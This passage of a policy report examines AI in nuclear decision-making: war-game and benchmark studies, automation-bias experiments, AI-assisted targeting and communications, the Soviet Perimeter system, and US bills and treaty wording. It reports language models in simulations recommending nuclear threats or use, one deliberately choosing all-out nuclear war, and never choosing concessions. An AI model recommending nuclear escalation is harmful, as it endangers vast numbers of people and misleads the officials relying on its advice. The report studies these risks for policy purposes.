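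*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and made the crisis explicitly nuclear. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

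Payne's paper uses its most quotable figure, 95 per cent, in two ways. In one passage it is the share of games in which both sides made at least a nuclear signal, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. In another it is the share of games with "tactical nuclear use", which normally means strikes with smaller weapons on military targets. Payne gives every action a number and counts anything from 450 upwards as use, which includes a threat against cities (850) and a final warning (950), although neither involves firing a weapon. Payne reports three strategic threats that came before any nuclear use, so the share of games with a strike may be lower than 95 per cent.

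All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only once by deliberate choice, by Gemini. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum.

Time limits seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 reached 450 or above in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. A model that seems cautious in a test without time pressure might therefore give much more aggressive advice in a fast crisis. However, the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. In one, the models read that whichever side struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

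The rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more forceful action on a turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which Payne calls "somewhat alarming". That is less surprising given that a concession would usually have cost territory, but the same pattern would still be a problem in a tool that generates options, because staff who relied on it might never be shown a concession.

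*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to advising a leader. A team from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They asked eight models to recommend one of a fixed set of actions to a named country. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Llama 4 Maverick and four from Chinese developers. Each model answered every version of every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

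In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. These results look far milder than Payne's, partly because the two studies counted differently. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 32 choices, and a game counted towards the 95 per cent if either player chose nuclear use even once. If a model chose nuclear use 2 per cent of the time, with each choice independent, about 48 per cent of such games would include it (1 − 0.98³²). The remaining gap probably comes from Payne's scoring, his scenarios and the long exchanges between opponents.

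The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would see a confident answer and no sign that the next might differ. Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea but 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

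The benchmark also offers some evidence on missing options. In a small follow-up, the researchers added "none of the above" and let the models propose something else. The models proposed an alternative in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. All 14 arms control alternatives were conditional cooperation. The experts who wrote and reviewed the original list had left that option out, which shows that people also omit options.

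Unlike the studies by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human players. It used a two-move war game about a conflict between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The human experts and the simulated players agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The simulation's aggressiveness depended on the model and on whether the researchers had it write out a discussion between the players or only state their actions. In these discussions, the simulated players barely interacted, and the simulation could not reproduce the effects of the players' backgrounds and preferences. A leader who used a model to simulate a group of advisers would probably lose much of the disagreement that makes real advisers useful.

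None of these experiments had an official receive a model's advice and then decide what to do. They show what a tool might recommend, but the influence measure I depends on how people respond, which needs a separate test. A model can also behave differently once a military adds its own instructions, documents and software tools, so results for the commercial version are only a rough guide to the military one.

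Simulations are more useful for showing that a tool is flawed than for showing that it is safe. If a ranking tool gives different answers to the same question, the flaw is clear without an experiment involving generals. But a tool that answers consistently can still be unsafe. In the benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

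Experiments on automation bias test how people respond to advice from automated systems. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly obscured aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

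Participants changed their answer after 23 per cent of suggestions. When the suggestion came from an AI, the rate depended on their background in AI (their knowledge, familiarity and experience). It was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25 per cent at middling levels and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to people with a little background who feel that they understand AI but don't yet see its limits. Many senior officials may be in that position, though the survey didn't test them. Changing an answer is only an indirect sign of automation bias, because many of the suggestions were correct.

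Kahn and colleagues have since given the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right, where this mistake was impossible. The estimates for wrong advice alone, adjusted for differences between the groups, are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

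Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI reduce automation bias. This is plausible, but they acknowledge they can't prove it, and the two surveys took place three years apart. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, a tendency called algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to include people who kept an answer the AI had just confirmed. The number of trials analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

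Both over-reliance on automated systems and distrust of them have contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 involving the Patriot air-defence system, in which three people died after errors in automated tracking and identification. The crews had usually relied on the automatic settings. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification. A rule requiring leaders always to distrust the machine would therefore create its own dangers.

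Testing a tool doesn't necessarily make people use it more carefully. The cadets changed their answers after 8.5 per cent of suggestions from a source described as extensively tested, against 4.6 per cent from one still in testing. Trusting the tested source more is sensible if the label is accurate, but in this experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. So if a tool has been right every day for a year, people may be especially likely to miss its first serious error.

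The aircraft task could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. A missing option would cause this kind of error.

### A human in the loop with six minutes or an hour

Governments often answer these worries by promising to keep a human in the loop. A good argument for this is that a person can refuse to act on a machine's output, as Petrov did in 1983. It is harder to determine what that person needs in order to refuse for good reasons.

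Suppose a leader has six minutes to decide how to respond to a one-page report from a language model. According to the report, a rival has launched missiles and more launches are likely. The leader can't tell which of these claims rest on strong evidence. His aides have read the same page and know no more than he does, and nobody in the room has access to the satellite and radar data or to the analysts who know it. He can still refuse to give an order, or stop one before the missiles leave. He may start a nuclear war if he believes a false report, or lose the forces he was trying to protect if he rejects a true one.

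If the same leader had an hour and a second assessment from analysts who worked from the original data without seeing the AI's page, he could compare the two. If they disagreed, he would know that something was wrong and have people who could explain why.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose that in six minutes the leader catches 20 per cent of the serious errors in the AI's page because they seem implausible to him, and misses 80 per cent. In an hour, analysts catch 80 per cent of the errors he would have missed, so 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 per cent of all serious errors get through. But if the analysts read the AI's page first, and this halves the share they catch to 40 per cent, then 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 per cent get through.

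A treaty that required only a human in the loop would permit all three uses. The four-question test prohibits the six-minute use because nobody can check the page in time. The one-hour use can be ancillary if the second assessment is truly separate. Nobody can undo a launch, so this use satisfies question 4 only if the leader gives no irreversible order until he has heard that assessment. Until then, he can still discard a false belief and stand down any forces he has put on alert.

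A defender of keeping a human in the loop might reply that the leader with six minutes should wait. That is good advice, but leaders who rely on launch on warning may feel unable to follow it, and a treaty has to allow for that pressure.

### A display, a summariser and an option ranker

**A clock-and-map display** shows where missiles are and how long remains before the first impact. A simple version may not count as AI. If a model estimates the tracks and arrival times, the display reaches a nuclear function, and an error could change the outcome, since a countdown that reads six minutes instead of twelve might rush a leader into an order. The use is ancillary if an officer can quickly work out the arrival time from separate radar data and correct the clock, and if nobody gives an irreversible order based on the display alone. It is prohibited if the model decides which tracks to show and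 nobody has time to look at the others. Even a correct countdown adds pressure, which the test does not cover.

**A report summariser** is prohibited when a leader has time to read only its summary. It is ancillary when used for a routine morning briefing, provided that staff can check the summary against the original reports before anyone acts on it. Links from each sentence to its source would help staff find false statements but not omissions, so someone would also have to read the most important reports in full.

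**An option ranker** is the hardest of the three to check. Officials can verify some of the facts behind a ranking, such as how many bombers are ready to fly, but they have no correct answer to check against for how much weight to give to deterrence or civilian lives. Jensen and colleagues set no correct answers for their scenarios, partly because experts can disagree sharply. Running the ranker again is not an independent check and might only produce a different order. The treaty should prohibit its use in a fast crisis, and the same goes for a tool that generates the only list of options a leader sees.

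With more time, a ranker could qualify as ancillary if the staff gave the leader their own ranked list first and the leader heard the case for both lists before giving any irreversible order. It could be more useful in peacetime planning, months before anyone might need the result. Planners could finish their own list and then use the model to check for options they had missed. They could reject its suggestions, and the model could add options but not remove any.

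## Targeting and strike planning

Planners prepare nuclear options in advance by choosing the targets, the weapon for each and its arrival time. AI could help with much of this work at fairly low risk while people have time to review the results, but the risk is far greater when staff use AI to change targets during a crisis.

### How planners build a strike plan

In the United States, the president sets out the purposes for which the country might use nuclear weapons. The defence secretary turns this guidance into more detailed instructions, and Strategic Command writes the plans. In outline, the work has five steps:

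1. Develop targets. Analysts study places such as an air base for nuclear bombers, work out what each one does and record where it is.
2. Match weapons to targets. Planners estimate what each available weapon would do to the target, and to people and buildings nearby.
3. Set timing and routes. They work out when each weapon must leave and which path it will follow, so that one explosion does not destroy the next weapon to arrive.
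4. Write the plan. Staff combine the strikes into options of different sizes, and lawyers and senior officers review them.
5. Revise the plan in a crisis. If the bombers leave the base, for example, planners may remove it from the plan or look for the aircraft elsewhere.

An error in the first step can go uncorrected through all the later steps. If a model labels a civilian airport as a bomber base, planners may choose the right weapon and timing and still produce a plan to destroy the wrong place. In peacetime, they have months to notice the error and correct the plan before any leader uses it.

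A long review helps only if the reviewers look at different evidence. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that his officers had meant to nominate a Yugoslav arms agency but had located it by a flawed method. Reviewers missed the mistake because their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. China did not accept that the bombing was an accident.

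### Changing targets in a crisis

Adaptive targeting means updating and re-ranking targets as new intelligence arrives or conditions change. Saltini and colleagues describe how AI software might do this by merging new data from satellites, drones and other sensors with records of known sites. It would then rank the targets by threat, importance and current position, and might suggest moving a weapon from one target to another. After a strike, images of the damage would go back into the system.

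The account is not entirely clear about when people would step in. In one passage the system "automatically adjusts the target priority list", while in another officers review and approve changes before anyone carries them out. Both could be true if the software reorders the list first and officers approve the strikes later. But those officers might never look at a target the software had moved to the bottom. It would be safer to keep the old list in force until someone accepted each change.

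Faster transmission can also remove a check. A shared computer network on American ships and submarines can pass new targeting data directly to the onboard systems that need it, so nobody has to transfer it by hand. Saltini and colleagues expect this to reduce delays and human error. However, a sailor who transfers data by hand may notice that a target looks wrong.

Most of this is informed guesswork. Much of the American system is secret, so Saltini and colleagues inferred the possible roles of AI from open sources. They expect targeting to be a secondary use of AI, after warning and decision support.

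There is a reasonable case for adaptive targeting. A fixed plan may send a weapon to a garage that the missile launchers left yesterday. If staff cannot update the plan, a leader might order a larger strike to cover every place the launchers could have gone, or strike early before they move. But reliable tracking creates a temptation to strike first, and constant updates could add to it. No public evidence shows which effect would be stronger.

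### Software that already does this work

Nuclear forces relied on computers for targeting long before machine learning. The Minuteman missile, which entered service in 1962, carried a digital guidance computer. American nuclear cruise missiles of the 1980s navigated by comparing the height of the ground below them with a stored map. Crews can change a missile's target quickly by computer. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other, but critics pointed out that neither side could verify the change and that crews could restore the old targets within minutes.

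A treaty that simply banned "AI in targeting" might ban software that nuclear forces cannot work without, or it might ban none of that software, depending on how it defined AI. The broad definition in a 2020 US law, for example, could cover a decades-old program that follows fixed rules to recommend a weapon for each target.

Drafters could deal with existing software in three ways. The table applies each to four invented programs under a treaty that otherwise bans AI in targeting.

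| Approach | Trajectory calculator from the 1970s | Old planning system with a newly trained model inside | New machine-learning damage model, reviewed over months | Old fixed-rule program that reassigns weapons in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt old systems | Allowed | Allowed, unless an update ends the exemption | Banned | Allowed |
| Exempt fixed-rule software | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
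| Judge each function afresh | Allowed | Depends on the time to check it | Allowed | Banned if nobody can check it in time |

Exempting old systems would be the easiest rule to negotiate, since no state would have to remove anything. But states update their software all the time, and a system may keep its old name after it gets a new model. The exemption would also be unequal. Saltini and colleagues describe the American and Russian command systems as products of the Cold War, whereas China has a simpler system and can add modern technology without adapting it to old equipment. A cut-off date would probably exempt more American and Russian software than Chinese, so China would have good reason to object.

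Exempting fixed-rule software would allow some programs that are very hard to check. Even if an engineer can explain every written mathematical rule a program uses to reassign hundreds of weapons, an officer with ten minutes to review the new assignment can't work out whether it makes sense.

Judging each function separately gives the most sensible results but takes the most work. States could begin with programs that can change a target during a crisis, and clear the simpler ones in groups. Some governments would refuse to discuss their targeting software at all, but that would be a problem for any treaty on this subject.

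### American bills on nuclear targeting

A bill in the US Congress, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), would have denied federal money for using an autonomous weapons system that lacked meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon or "to select or engage targets" for a launch. The bill defined meaningful human control as human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of the time, location and manner of use.

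Despite its reference to selecting targets, the bill would probably not have covered a planning program that chooses targets but cannot fire a weapon. It took its definition of an autonomous weapons system from a Pentagon directive, which requires a weapon system that can both select and engage targets without further human intervention.

The American Institute of Physics' 2023 entry for the bill lists 25 co-sponsors, five of them Republicans, but no action after the bill's introduction in the House on 26 April 2023. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

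In June 2026, US Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a broader bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It would forbid the Department of Defense to use AI "for the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon" or to carry out a launch or detonation. The ban would cover all AI, not only autonomous weapons, and would make no exception for AI under human control.

But Gillibrand's draft does not define "selection", so it is unclear whether a damage model that helps planners choose between two targets would count as selecting one. The draft also lists AI for selecting nuclear targets among the uses that a senior official must approve in writing, after testing and legal review. The ban would presumably prevail, since the approval process does not authorise anything that another section forbids. Still, a government that wanted to use such a tool could exploit the overlap.

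Small differences in wording can change which systems a definition covers. Another bill in the US Senate, the *HALO Act* (2026), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. Because of the word "or", a weapon system that could do only one of the three would qualify.

The rule with the best chance of becoming law covers launch and detonation decisions but not targeting. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that bans using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not include Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting. Its Republican majority accepted the ban on launch decisions, which suggests that a treaty limited to those decisions would also find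 more support in Washington than one that covered targeting.

Even the narrower ban was not yet law in mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that the House had passed its defence bill in July, while Democrats had held up the Senate version over spending and the war with Iran. Negotiators were working on a compromise, and a vote was unlikely before December. According to Liang, the House committee's version is less specific and would require the Pentagon to update its own directive.

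President Trump separately ordered the Pentagon to rewrite that directive in June. The 2023 bill guarded against later changes by using the directive as it stood on the day of enactment. A treaty should go further by stating its definitions in full, because otherwise one party could change its obligations by editing its own rules.

### Conventional weapons that could hit nuclear forces

All of these nuclear provisions concern a country's own nuclear weapons, but AI-guided conventional weapons could also attack another country's. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones it had smuggled into Russia to damage aircraft at several bases, including bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. People had chosen the targets, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

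Entanglement is the overlap between conventional and nuclear forces, such as missiles that can carry either kind of warhead and command posts that serve both. Saltini and colleagues point out that entanglement makes it hard for an adversary to tell whether an action is nuclear or conventional. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead, so software that searches for its launchers during a conventional war may select nuclear ones, and Chinese leaders could conclude that the attacker was trying to destroy their nuclear forces.

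American conventional and nuclear forces may become more entangled. The Senate committee's defence bill includes a study of affordable air-launched missiles that could carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). The committee also wants a briefing on whether to make one Air Force command a national centre for conventional-nuclear integration. If one program chose targets for both versions of a missile, a ban limited to nuclear weapons would cover the program only when the missile carried a nuclear warhead.

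The four-question test does not settle this case, because its first question is whether an output reaches a nuclear function, and a conventional strike is not one. Drafters could extend the question to the other side's nuclear functions, but it might then cover most AI targeting in a war with a nuclear-armed state. A separate rule could require people to check the original evidence before any AI-selected strike on nuclear forces, their command posts or their warning sensors.

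Suppose software proposes 500 targets a week for conventional strikes, and ten of them are nuclear launchers. Officers could easily give those ten an extra check, but they have to know which ten they are. If the software identifies 90 per cent of the nuclear launchers, an average of one a week will not get the extra check.

A state could close this gap by checking every launcher of a type that can carry nuclear weapons, whatever warhead it has at the time. Commanders would have good reason to object if the launchers were firing conventional missiles at their troops, because the check would slow their response. The rule would therefore have to set a time limit for the check that commanders could accept.

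### Vehicles that steer themselves

Some weapons travel to their targets without human steering. Poseidon, a Russian underwater vehicle with a nuclear reactor and a nuclear warhead, may be the most extreme example. Russian television showed a design in 2015, Vladimir Putin announced the weapon in 2018, and in October 2025 he said Russia had tested it under nuclear power.

Published figures for the warhead's yield range from about 2 to 100 megatons, and estimates of the vehicle's speed also vary widely. Russia has not explained how much of the navigation the vehicle does on its own, whether a crew can recall it, or what it does if it gets lost.

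Communicating with a deep-running vehicle is likely to be difficult because water blocks most radio waves, and even the very-low-frequency signals that navies send to submarines reach only a limited depth. The vehicle could be out of contact for most of its journey. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, a journey of 7,000 kilometres would take 70 hours. If two governments agreed to a ceasefire on the first day, they might still be unable to stop the weapon from arriving on the third.

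Read literally, the four-question test might also ban ordinary nuclear missiles. An error in a missile's guidance software can change where the warhead lands, and after launch nobody can check the software or recall the missile. Drafters could avoid this by distinguishing software that chooses a target from software that steers towards a point people have chosen. Steering software does not change the target, provided that a weapon that goes badly off course will not explode. Some warheads already have sensors that prevent arming unless the weapon has experienced the expected flight conditions.

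The treaty would prohibit software that chose between several harbours, or that decided whether to attack after losing contact. The ban should therefore apply to Poseidon if it can pick a new target when it finds the first one defended. If it instead follows a set route to a set point, it is more like a very slow missile, and the main objection to it is that nobody may be able to recall it.

Gillibrand's bill makes a similar distinction for weapons in general. It classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the targets, even if software then ranks those targets, times the shot and guides the weapon to them. A nuclear treaty would need a stricter rule, because the timing of a nuclear strike is part of the decision to launch it.

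### When planning time shrinks

A route-conflict checker looks for places where two aircraft or weapons would be too close together at the same time. It contributes to targeting, and a missed conflict could lead to the loss of a bomber or make a strike fail. But planners can plot the two paths themselves, often within minutes, and change the route before anyone flies it. The checker is ancillary in peacetime and could remain so in a crisis. It would need to be reassessed if it began resolving conflicts by cancelling strikes or reassigning weapons to other targets.

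A damage model can change how many weapons a plan uses. Suppose planners want a 90 per cent chance of destroying a target and each weapon independently has a 70 per cent chance. Two weapons are enough, because 1 − 0.3² = 91 per cent. If the model wrongly puts each weapon's chance at 50 per cent, planners will assign four, because three would give only 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 per cent.

The damage model is ancillary in peacetime because planners have months to recheck it, but they may still miss errors. The scholar Lynn Eden has documented that American planners calculated blast damage for decades while largely leaving out fire damage. A model trained on their results would probably have repeated the omission, so the method used to recheck a damage model should not share its assumptions.

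A tool that reassigns targets in a crisis is the most dangerous of the three, and whether people can check it depends on simple arithmetic:

time needed = number of changes × minutes per check ÷ number of teams

Suppose the tool proposes 40 changes, a team needs 15 minutes to check each one against the original images, and five teams are available. Checking them all takes 40 × 15 ÷ 5 = 120 minutes. If the staff have a day for this, the use can count as ancillary, as long as the old plan stays in force until people approve each change and nobody gives an irreversible order before then.

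If the staff have only 30 minutes, the teams can check ten changes, leaving 30 unchecked. If each change has a 2 per cent chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one unchecked change is wrong is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent. The treaty would prohibit this use, even though the code is the same as when the staff had a day.

A state could keep the tool by training 20 teams instead of five, or by limiting the tool to ten changes at a time. It could also discard any unchecked changes and use the plan reviewed in peacetime. That plan might send a weapon to an empty garage, which military planners would consider a serious weakness.

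The damage model can change class in the same way. If the reassignment tool uses it to match weapons to targets that appeared an hour ago, planners won't have months to repeat the calculation. Unless they had a quick separate method, such as tables prepared in peacetime, the treaty would prohibit that use of the model too.

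## Communications and launch execution

Nuclear communications must deliver launch orders to crews and block false orders, which could start a war. American specialists call these two demands the always/never rule. In *On the Precipice*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) calls the first demand positive control, meaning that forces can always use nuclear weapons exactly as ordered. The second is negative control, meaning that nobody can ever use them without the president's explicit authorisation. An AI tool that improves one kind of control may weaken the other.

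### What the links must carry

In the American system, communications links first carry conference calls between leaders. After calls to assess warning data, participants coordinate a response in missile attack conferences and oversee the sending of orders in execution conferences. These conferences connect the president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command. Each call follows a script so that staff pass on critical facts quickly and record decisions accurately.

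If the president orders a strike, he proves his identity with codes on a card that he keeps on or near him. The Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command then write an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and send it by several routes at once, including radio, protected satellites and aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. The system needs spare routes because nuclear explosions can black out radio and damage electronics, and an attack may already have destroyed some command posts.

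Crews check a launch order against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must each confirm it and act on it, and neither knows enough to complete the critical steps alone. Most American nuclear weapons also have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that block arming without an authorised code. Hays points out that designers meant the locks to slow the process and leave time for a last human check, which conflicts with AI tuned for speed.

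The same links must carry orders to stop, which may still reach a bomber crew in time for it to turn back.

### Moving, changing, validating and originating messages

AI could do four different things to a message, and they carry very different risks.

| What the AI does | Invented example | What an error could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Moves it | Finds a way around a damaged relay | A late or lost message |
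| Changes it or sets its priority | Restores missing words on a poor conference line | Leaders hear something nobody said, or an urgent message waits |
| Validates it | Tells a submarine crew that an order is genuine | The crew obeys a false order or refuses a real one |
| Originates it | Sends an order when leaders do not answer | A launch that no leader ordered |

Software that relays an encrypted message doesn't need to decrypt it, and the crew should be able to detect any alteration using their codes, so the main danger is that the software fails to deliver the message.

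Software that changes a message can do harm that an authentication code would not reveal. A speech model that fills in missing sounds might turn "we can't confirm an attack" into "we can confirm an attack", in a voice that everyone on the call recognizes. Software that prioritizes messages can be dangerous even if it changes no words, for example if it places a cancellation behind a queue of status reports.

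Machine learning is particularly unsuited to validation, because an authentication code either matches or doesn't. A hypothetical code of eight letters and digits would have about 2.8 trillion possible values, so a single guess would almost certainly fail. A model that recognises 99.9 per cent of false orders would still accept one in 1,000. Validation is also one of the safeguards that AI should not compromise under section 1638, the US policy on AI in nuclear systems.

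### What American officials want from AI

The clearest public proposal is to use AI to route messages. At a 2025 symposium, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said that AI should find "the fastest and most secure pathway" from the decision-maker to the forces, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). He said that signals might travel in a hundred directions and that a human operator would not be able to tell which paths an enemy had compromised. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to spot trends in cybersecurity data and to predict maintenance needs.

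Neuman also wanted a human in the loop to check the transmitted data. But a person who cannot judge the paths cannot check the route the software selects. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara assured the same audience that the president would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, but that assurance doesn't cover a routing program that fails to deliver the president's decision.

The danger depends on whether the software chooses one route or adds to the existing ones. Suppose an order goes out on four independent routes, each with a 60 per cent chance of surviving an attack. The chance that at least one copy arrives is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97 per cent. If software sends the order only on the route it rates best, and that route has a 90 per cent chance of working, the order is about four times as likely not to arrive. Neuman did not say that AI would replace simultaneous transmission, and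 a treaty could forbid it.

New equipment may make such software easier to install. In July 2025 the Space Force announced a $2.8 billion contract for the first two satellites of the Evolved Strategic Satcom system. Hays describes the system's design as modular and ready for future AI, and expects it to support automated anomaly detection and communications that adapt to conditions. He adds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

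His own risk table rates routine monitoring of communications links as low-risk. It gives a medium rating to automated routing that isolates a command post, and to reconfigured networks that bypass decision-makers and so shift authority to someone else. This second risk is easy to underestimate. If American command centres on the ground stop working, an officer aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures. A routing error that made working centres appear to have failed might mislead that officer about who was still in charge, though outsiders don't know what other checks the procedures contain.

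### Perimeter and automated retaliation

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, worked once someone had activated it. It used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect any nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was no link, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

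By this account, Perimeter was semi-autonomous because software transferred launch authority but a person still had to order the launch. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who worked on the system, also described a human crew. Popular accounts often describe Perimeter as able to launch by itself. Soviet planners reportedly considered a fully automatic version, but there is no good public evidence that they put one into service.

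Perimeter's present condition is also uncertain. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it existed and was on duty, while Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it "may still be active in some form". Nobody outside Russia can say with confidence whether its sensors, rules or human role have changed, or if it now uses machine learning.

Yarynich made a serious argument for such a system. He thought it made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who trusted it to guarantee retaliation could wait out a doubtful warning. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States needed its own version. But Britain prepares for the loss of its government with sealed letters, in which the prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if all contact is lost. The letters may order a nuclear strike, but they don't rely on sensors to detect that the government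 has been destroyed.

Perimeter's two conditions also give less protection than they seem to, because a single nuclear accident or terrorist bomb in the capital could both cause the explosion and cut the link to the leadership. The officer in the bunker would then see both signs of war even though no war had begun.

Under the four-question test, Perimeter is prohibited if the officer cannot reach anyone outside the system to check its conclusion. He also cannot undo a launch. However, drafters would have to define AI broadly enough to include Perimeter, because the Soviet version followed fixed rules.

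### Testing automated threats on members of parliament

A state might also automate retaliation to frighten a rival during a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people in Britain would react. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

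In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect NATO's missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed his orders. The researchers then asked how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line, and whether Britain should help cross it.

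They ran the experiment three times. The table shows the effect of automation compared with the threat under Putin's control.

| | First public survey | Second public survey | Members of parliament (MPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and sample | September 2023; 800 people | February 2024; about 1,060 people | October 2024; 117 MPs |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference; about 39% in both versions |
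| Support for crossing Putin's line | Lower; 20% strongly opposed it, against 10.9% | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

Each person in the public surveys read one version. The second survey dropped a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, which made the contrast between the versions less stark. Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions, in random order.

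The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat even though they thought Russia was no more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. Or they may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they backed down. The experiment did not test either explanation.

A nine-point shift in a sample of 117 is only about ten people, and reading both versions may have drawn the MPs' attention to the difference. A real government would also have to judge whether the automated system existed, which the scenario settled in advance. The results are decent evidence that automation can make a target somewhat more cautious, but they don't show whether a leader would give up control of their own weapons to get that effect.

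### Why a ban would bind the states most tempted

Schwartz and Horowitz compare a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel may win, because the opponent knows that this driver can no longer swerve. An automated launch system similarly limits a leader's ability to back down, which can make a threat believable when it would otherwise look suicidal.

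*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a commentary on the experiment, identifies several kinds of states that might find automating a launch attractive. One might fear that a stronger enemy could kill its leaders before they gave an order. Another might expect to lose a conventional war quickly, or already be losing and want to gamble. A ban would therefore require the most restraint from the governments that feel weakest, though Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders would still refuse to automate a launch.

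The risk also grows the longer an automated system is left on. If the system had a one in 1,000 chance of a false launch each day, a leader who left it on for a 30-day crisis would accept about a 3 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake (1 − 0.999³⁰).

Schwartz and Horowitz favour a binding multilateral ban but say that compliance would be extremely hard, if not impossible, to verify. No state would show its launch software to an enemy who might find a weakness in it. But a system can coerce a rival only if the rival knows about it, so a state that broke the ban to threaten a rival would probably have to announce that it had done so.

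A government could also bluff about having an automated launch system. A treaty should therefore prohibit threats of automated launch as well as the systems themselves, so that other parties could respond without first proving that the software exists. A ban on threats would do less against a secret retaliation system, which a government might build only to reassure itself. Better protection for its submarines and command posts would give it less reason to build one.

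### Cyber defence and the severed link

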